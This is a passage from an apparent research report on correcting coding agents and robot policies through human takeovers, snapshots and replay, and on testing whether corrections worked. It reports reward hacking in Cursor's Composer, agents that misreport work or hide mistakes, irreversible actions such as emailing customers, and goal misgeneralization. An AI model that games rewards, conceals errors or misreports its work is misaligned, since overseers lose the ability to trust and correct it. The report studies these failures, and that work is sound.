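4. The agent continues from the corrected state, which shows whether the correction was enough.

A commit in the version-control system Git doesn't record enough for this, because it holds only the project's tracked files, and the databases, installed packages and running programs also matter. Tang and colleagues recommend recording the project's state alongside the conversation, so that researchers can find causes the conversation doesn't show. The logging tool behind SWE-chat already links sessions to more than 54,000 checkpoints, and another team has turned some of the sessions into tasks that an agent can run again with a simulated user.

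The search in step 2 also needs a check that detects the fault, such as a failing test. But if the agent misread the request or chose a poor design on the first day, every test may pass, and someone has to read the record.

### Actions that a snapshot can't undo

Suppose an agent emails customers a wrong price at action 400, and someone notices at action 700. Restoring the snapshot from action 399 brings back the files, but the customers still have the email. If the agent replays the step, it sends a second email, unless an engineer has replaced the mail server with a stand-in. The stand-in can accept a message but can't show how the customers would have replied, so every later state in the replay is partly invented. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo a payment either, and a refund is a new transaction that doesn't erase the old one. Deleted data can be recovered only if a backup existed outside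 the agent's reach.

The decision can still become training data, because the state before the email is intact and the corrector can label it with the right action, such as asking the user first. Replay can't provide realistic practice at recovering afterwards, though, and it doesn't help the customers. In DAgger's guarantee, a step like sending this email has a large u, so the useful time to intervene is before it happens.

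Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, a session of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions cluster in certain uses, and most coding sessions have none.

Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied caused damage that was hard to reverse, including a release published without confirmation and deleted uncommitted work. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the episodes whose damage was easy to reverse. The agents mostly worked in short exchanges with a developer watching, so the low count is weak evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

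### The time it takes to read what the agent did

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the 50% horizon as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly 5 hours for its Claude Opus 4.5, and Baumann and colleagues cite one of 12 hours for Claude Code. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Supervisors do not read faster as horizons grow.

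These figures come from well-defined tasks, and real work may be harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even so, agents are taking on work that lasts longer than people want to watch.

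As an illustrative estimate of how long one correction would take, suppose an hour of agent work produces a record as long as that of five average user turns. At ten actions and 2,400 words per turn, that is 50 actions and 12,000 words. This is cautious, since the median user turn lasts under a minute. Suppose also that the reviewer reads 200 words a minute, that each failed task has one decisive wrong step, and that writing the correction takes five minutes.

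| How the reviewer finds the wrong step | One-hour task | 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole record | 65 minutes | 1,205 minutes |
| Reads a summary of 5% of the length, then the five actions around the step | 14 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Halves the range with snapshots at two minutes a check, then reads the same five actions | 23 minutes | 31 minutes |

A reviewer who reads each task in full and works eight hours a day makes seven corrections a day on one-hour tasks and one every two and a half days on 20-hour tasks. If half the tasks succeed and no test separates them from the failed ones, reading takes nearly twice as long per correction. For comparison, the team that corrected dexterous robot hands needed about 2.3 minutes for each takeover.

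The snapshot method needs only four more checks for a task with 20 times as many actions. Reading the agent's summary is quick on short tasks, but it helps only if the summary points to the right place, and an agent that misreports its work may also write a misleading summary.

Reviewers also become less careful as a session goes on. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding tasks with an agent and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the people rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers normally are. But the decline within a session is a reason to be wary of any scheme that asks one person to approve hundreds of steps.

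### Systems that already train on users' responses

The best-documented example is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates the model as often as every five hours. Cursor serves the current model to its users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions and converts their responses into rewards for reinforcement learning. It then tests the updated model for regressions and releases it. These frequent updates keep the data on-policy or nearly so, because the model in training is almost the same as the one users are responding to.

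In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often after this training, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't disclose the reward formula, the number of users or how an interruption counts. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also lists the fine-tuning data for a later version, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

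The training also went wrong in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. If Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward, the rate of edits would have dropped sharply. RLIF's reward has the same weakness, since a robot can avoid penalties by dawdling.

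Code completion, where the model suggests the next few lines, gives a simpler signal. Cursor retrained its completion model on whether users accepted suggestions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* publishes an open-source version of such a loop. Pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and making any other edit or letting ten seconds pass counts as rejecting it. Unlike feedback on a 20-hour task, each decision arrives within seconds and concerns one suggestion, so nobody has to work out which step caused it.

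*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* offers a way to use the words of a correction as well as the fact of it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets something else and complains. The method scores each token y_i of the original answer by

log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the original request, o is the user's complaint, y_<i is the answer before token i, and π is the model's probability. If the model gave the first word of its answer a probability of 50% without the complaint and 5% with it, the score is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. In effect, this is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model after reading the correction. The user doesn't have to write the right answer, but the complaint has to contain enough information for the model to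 tell what was wrong, and "It's still broken", sent after 20 hours of work, contains very little.

From their developers' descriptions, none of these systems appears to train on actions that a person took in the agent's place. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests agents in a related situation, where the user edits the code while the agent is working. The edits are simulated and deliberately conflict with the task. As future work, *SWE-Touch* proposes training on a wider range of edits, including helpful and half-correct ones. It also warns that agents should not automatically accept or undo user edits.

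### Whether human correction can keep up

Correcting plans is the most promising way to save a person's time. People reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions, which suggests that they actually read plans. They make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A 500-word plan takes two and a half minutes to read whether the task lasts one hour or 20. A rejected plan and the version the user accepts also form a ready-made pair for preference training.

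A good plan doesn't ensure good execution, though. In 38% of the episodes collected by Tang and colleagues, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated explicitly. Planning doesn't prevent such violations, which were a growing share of the total. Missing context also becomes apparent only when the work requires it.

AI reviewers can watch every step without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall in long sessions. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent misbehaves, for example by ignoring an instruction to use a particular tool, and nudges it back on course. The system was tested in production with thousands of developers. But Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence that a model could find the decisive step in a long session, because a wrong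 diagnosis of a bug looks like ordinary work, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous by itself.

If a model stronger than the agent exists, it can serve as a teacher and supply step-by-step corrections more cheaply than people can. But only the user can tell the agent what they wanted and didn't write down.

The strongest reason for doubt is that users' responses reflect only what users notice. An agent can reduce complaints by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to see, and both earn the same reward until someone finds the mistake. The share of misreported work grew in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, which makes this concern more serious, although they don't show that training on user responses caused the growth. They also doubt that continuous review by developers, which has so far caught most of the damage early, will scale to agents working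 in the background.

Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Such feedback may work for choosing between whole attempts at a task. To correct a single attempt of 1,000 actions, though, a person, a test or another model still has to find which actions to change.

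## Testing whether the corrections worked

The signs of progress that are easiest to measure in a correction loop are falling error on logged data and fewer takeovers. Either can improve while the policy gets no better at its task, so a team also needs to test the policy acting alone.

### Prediction error on logged data

Prediction error is the difference between the policy's action and the expert's in each recorded state, averaged over the log. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models that predicted a recorded steering signal about equally well, but one completed most of its test drives and the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A bad turn lasts only a few seconds, so it barely changes the average over a whole drive.

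Recorded states also leave out the situations the learner reaches through its own mistakes. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted comma.ai's driver-assistance model openpilot with five DAgger rounds in reconstructed scenes. On NAVSIM, which scores plans on logged driving, its policy scored 88.5 points and a planner called DrivoR scored 93.7. When each policy drove through reconstructed scenes, Lao Siji scored 0.907 out of 1 and DrivoR 0.349. This comparison is partly unfair to DrivoR, which had never trained in the simulator. But the same reversal appeared among variants of Lao Siji, where longer training on human logs gave the lowest open-loop error but added the most at-fault failures.

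*Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) reports that driving success correlates more closely with errors in the path a series of actions would produce than with errors in the separate actions. Measuring path errors offline can help discard weak candidates before expensive test runs, but it can't replace those runs.

### Takeover rates

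Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs when nobody helps, and the supervisor catches 90% of the failures. The log then contains 9 takeovers. If the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 40%, the log contains 4, even though the policy hasn't changed.

| Policy's failures without help | Share the supervisor catches | Takeovers | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
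| 10 in 100 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| 15 in 100 | 40% | 6 | 9 |

In the last row the policy has become clearly worse, yet the takeover rate is a third lower than in the first.

Attention can fade quickly when failures are rare. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, describes a long-known decline in people's ability to detect infrequent events, with most of the decline happening in the first 15 minutes of watching. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey of robotaxi test operators in which 43.8% felt bored and tired after an hour.

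Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

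Takeover counts can also overstate failures, since operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible and interrupt some runs that would have succeeded. In *Body and Soul* (2026), where an AI model supervised a robot policy, the policy failed in 85 scenes by itself. With the supervisor, it solved 37 of those but failed in 11 scenes that it had solved alone, and the supervisor intervened in all 11. In one apparent false alarm, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

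A falling takeover rate is still a useful measure of human labour. In *I3L*, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4% over four rounds, averaged over eight tasks. The evidence that the policies improved comes from running them without help, where average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%.

### Unassisted, blind tests

Success with a supervisor present is weak evidence of how well a policy works alone, so Hoque and colleagues report success with and without help separately. A combined score such as ROHE can't replace those two figures. In the last cable-routing round of one method that Ankile and colleagues tested, the operator and the robot together completed all 100 collection episodes, but the policy they were using had succeeded alone in 4 of 50 trials on separate test positions.

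Ankile and colleagues keep testing separate from collecting. Each test session works as follows:

1. The team writes down what counts as success and draws 50 starting positions that no policy has trained on.
2. The operator places the objects at a starting position, and every policy runs from that same placement under an anonymous label. The labels change at each new position.
3. Nobody intervenes, and the operator records each outcome under its label.
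4. After the session, the team matches the labels to the policies.

The labels prevent the operator from favouring a policy when placing objects or judging a close call. Running the policies in turn protects against changes in the lab. Ankile and colleagues cite a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the room. In the example report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator also took no part in data collection or training.

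Most teams run too few trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), an 18-point lead after 20 runs per policy still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy is the worse one. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 50 real runs per task, policy and condition, but even that is too few to detect small gains. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy by the usual calculation, which assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

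Starting both policies from the same positions makes the comparison more precise, because only the positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails show which is better. On a marker-insertion task, Ankile and colleagues compared a policy trained on guided collection with one trained on uniform collection in 300 pairs of runs. Only the guided policy succeeded in 78 pairs, and only the uniform policy succeeded in 43. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 times in 1,000.

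A new round of corrections often also brings more data, longer training and other changes, any of which could improve the policy. The direct test is to retrain without the corrections. When Gao and colleagues did this in their final training, Lao Siji's score dropped by 0.117, most of the 0.142 that the five rounds had added. They also found that the first two rounds produced most of the gain and that the last had no measurable effect.

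Counting failures by cause is just as informative. Across 433 test scenes, the rounds of correction cut the scenes in which the car left the road or its route from 56 to 16, while at-fault front collisions stayed at 15. The corrections covered steering but not slowing down. A hand-written rule that limits speed behind another vehicle prevented many collisions, and without it front collisions rose to 76. Crediting the whole score to the learned policy would therefore misjudge what it had learned.

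### Forgetting

*Forgetting* is the loss of an ability an earlier version of the policy had. DAgger guards against it by training on the data from every earlier round. I3L does the same and restarts each round from the same initial weights. *RoboCopilot* (2025) keeps updating one network during teaching for speed, and suggests retraining from scratch on all the data afterwards.

As another safeguard, Gao and colleagues switched off the new inputs in a quarter of the human-driving frames in each batch and trained the model to match the original openpilot model's plan on those frames. Leaving these frames out made no measurable difference to the score, and the researchers did not check whether the frames had preserved the original skills.

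Keeping old data in the training set reduces the risk that a new round makes the policy worse, but doesn't remove it. On the same 50 cable-routing positions, Ankile and colleagues' HG-DAgger policy succeeded 8 times after round three, 4 after round four and 9 after round five, although its dataset only grew. Differences that small could be due to chance. In I3L's strawberry-picking simulation, a policy trained with Sirius's weighting varied more, scoring 78.8%, 37.6% and 78.8% in successive rounds. A team that always deployed the newest version would have deployed the one that scored 37.6%.

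Testing each new version on data from the first round can reveal forgetting. *ASH* (2026) did this for the part of a game-playing agent that infers which move a player made. Over eight rounds, its accuracy on held-out first-round data stayed between 68.9% and 78.6%, with no downward trend.

For a policy that acts, the equivalent is to rerun cases that earlier rounds had solved, but some results will change by chance. Suppose a policy has a 70% chance of success at each of 100 starting positions. It solves about 70 of them. If it runs again with no further training, it will solve about 49 of those 70 and 21 of the 30 it failed, so it will look as if the policy has forgotten 21 cases and the corrections have fixed 21 others. Real failures cluster at hard positions, which makes the effect smaller. Running the old policy again alongside the new one, several times per case, removes the effect.

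### Test scenes from the training logs

Driving frames recorded a second apart show the same road, weather and traffic. If a team splits its frames at random, near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, and a policy can score well by memorizing the drives. Each whole drive, and preferably each whole route, should therefore go into either the training or the test set. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to hold out whole repositories.

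Training data can also overlap with a public benchmark. Some of Lao Siji's training scenes came from the same logs as 68 of the 100 routes in Odyssey, a driving benchmark. Gao and colleagues checked whether the policy gained an advantage over other models on those routes. They measured an advantage of only 1.4 points, but the uncertainty was about 13 points either way, so they couldn't rule out a real advantage.

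A test set also becomes a less reliable measure as researchers use it to make design choices. The 433 scenes did not overlap with the training scenes, but Gao and colleagues used scores on them to choose their training recipe, their driving rules and the version they submitted. They therefore call the scenes a development set. Their held-out result is third place on the private leaderboard of a driving competition.

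Scenes built from takeovers, like those Ren and colleagues reconstructed from production cars, are also biased because they contain only failures that somebody caught. In the example with a 40% catch rate, six of every ten failures are missing from both the training data and the test. A policy could then pass every test scene and still fail in 6 of 100 runs. Reviewers can find the missing failures by grading a random sample of unassisted runs, including runs that nobody flagged, without knowing which version produced each run.

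### The rule behind a corrected action

A correction gives the right action in one state but doesn't identify which features of the state made it right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from camera images. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. This network can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The other network never sees the dashboard, so it has to learn to brake for the pedestrian.

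In *causal confusion*, a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. This can lower prediction error while making the policy perform worse. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which a policy that saw the car's past positions had a lower error on held-out data than one that did not, but drove about half as far and collided about twice as often.

Corrections in the learner's own states do help here. When the confused car rolls towards a pedestrian with the light off and the expert says "brake", that label contradicts the wrong rule. But in most states both rules give the same action, so most labels are wasted. de Haan and colleagues look for the useful ones:

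1. Train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Each subset is a guess about what the expert pays attention to.
2. Let these policies act, and find the states where they disagree most.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in those states only, and keep the subset that agrees best.

If no expert is available, the system can run the candidate policies in the environment and compare their total rewards instead. The researchers tested both options on tasks where they had added the agent's previous action to its inputs as a misleading cue. In two control tasks, targeted questions beat DAgger with far fewer labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to reach a similar reward when driving a car up a hill, and tens of thousands when controlling a hopping robot. On three Atari games, expert questions didn't work, but running the policies brought large improvements. The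 method needs inputs that separate into distinct variables, and the researchers planted the cues themselves, so the results may not carry over to messier problems.

Later work has looked for ways to identify the right cues with less effort. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state and masks misleading inputs without querying the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look. Collecting more labels may not be enough. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot-learning experiments in which learned reward functions still relied on misleading cues despite large numbers of human preference judgements.

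*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) found a related problem in robot arms. When the policies' readings of an object's position are unreliable, they rely on the robot's sense of its own position, which is the anchor. Such a policy looks robust on logged data because errors in the readings hardly change its actions, but this protection disappeared in use. Across 16 policies, the less a policy had reacted to these errors on logged data, the less often it succeeded in use, even with perfect readings.

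### Skill errors and goal errors

A car that tries to stop for a pedestrian but brakes too late has made a *skill error*. An agent makes a *goal error* when it competently pursues the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to fit its training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin's position correlated strongly with the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

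A correction loop can easily miss that an agent has learned the wrong goal. While the coin stays at the end of the level, an agent that has only learned to go to the end still succeeds, so the supervisor has no reason to step in and no label separates reaching the end from collecting the coin. When someone moves the coin and corrects the agent, the label shows how to reach the coin in that level. The agent may learn to collect coins, or it may only learn to turn back in levels that look like that one.

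No published experiment appears to settle which of these an expert's corrections usually teach. The closest evidence comes from agents trained on rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses three simple games, two of them about finding cheese. It divides their levels into *distinguishing* levels, where the true goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour, and ordinary levels, where they don't. The experiments varied the number of distinguishing levels in training and the method for choosing training levels. In the two cheese games, every agent did well on the ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, agents that scored low on the true goal scored high on the substitute, which training had never rewarded, so they had the skill but the wrong goal.

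The same scoring works for a corrected policy. Suppose an engineer tests three learners in the coin game, with these invented results.

| Learner | Coin in its usual place: collects it | Coin moved: collects it | Coin moved: goes to the end without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, good skills | 95% | 91% | 2% |
| Wrong goal, good skills | 95% | 8% | 88% |
| Right goal, poor skills | 45% | 41% | 6% |

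The usual test can't distinguish a learner that has learned the goal from one that has learned only the corrected cases. After correcting the learner with the coin moved, the engineer should test it on both the corrected positions and new ones. If it collects 90% of the coins in both, it has probably learned the goal. If it collects 90% in the corrected positions but 12% in the new ones, it has learned only the corrected cases. A coding agent needs the same kind of test, with tasks where the visible tests pass although the bug remains, because an agent that aims to pass tests and one that aims to fix bugs behave the same on other tasks.

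Changing one thing at a time makes test results easier to interpret. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does this for robot arms in 8,000 simulated cases, for example by moving the target object while keeping the instruction the same. It also records whether the policy received a new observation after the change. If the robot reaches for the old spot before receiving one, the failure doesn't show that it has the wrong goal or is bad at grasping.

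Whether a supervisor's help rescues a run is a poor guide to the kind of error the robot made. *Body and Soul* sorted the robot's 85 failures into 29 wrong decisions, 50 faulty movements and 6 unclear cases before looking at the effects of supervision. The supervisor rescued 11 of the wrong decisions (38%) and 24 of the faulty movements (48%), a difference that could be due to chance. To sort failures, an engineer has to look at what the policy was heading for when it failed.
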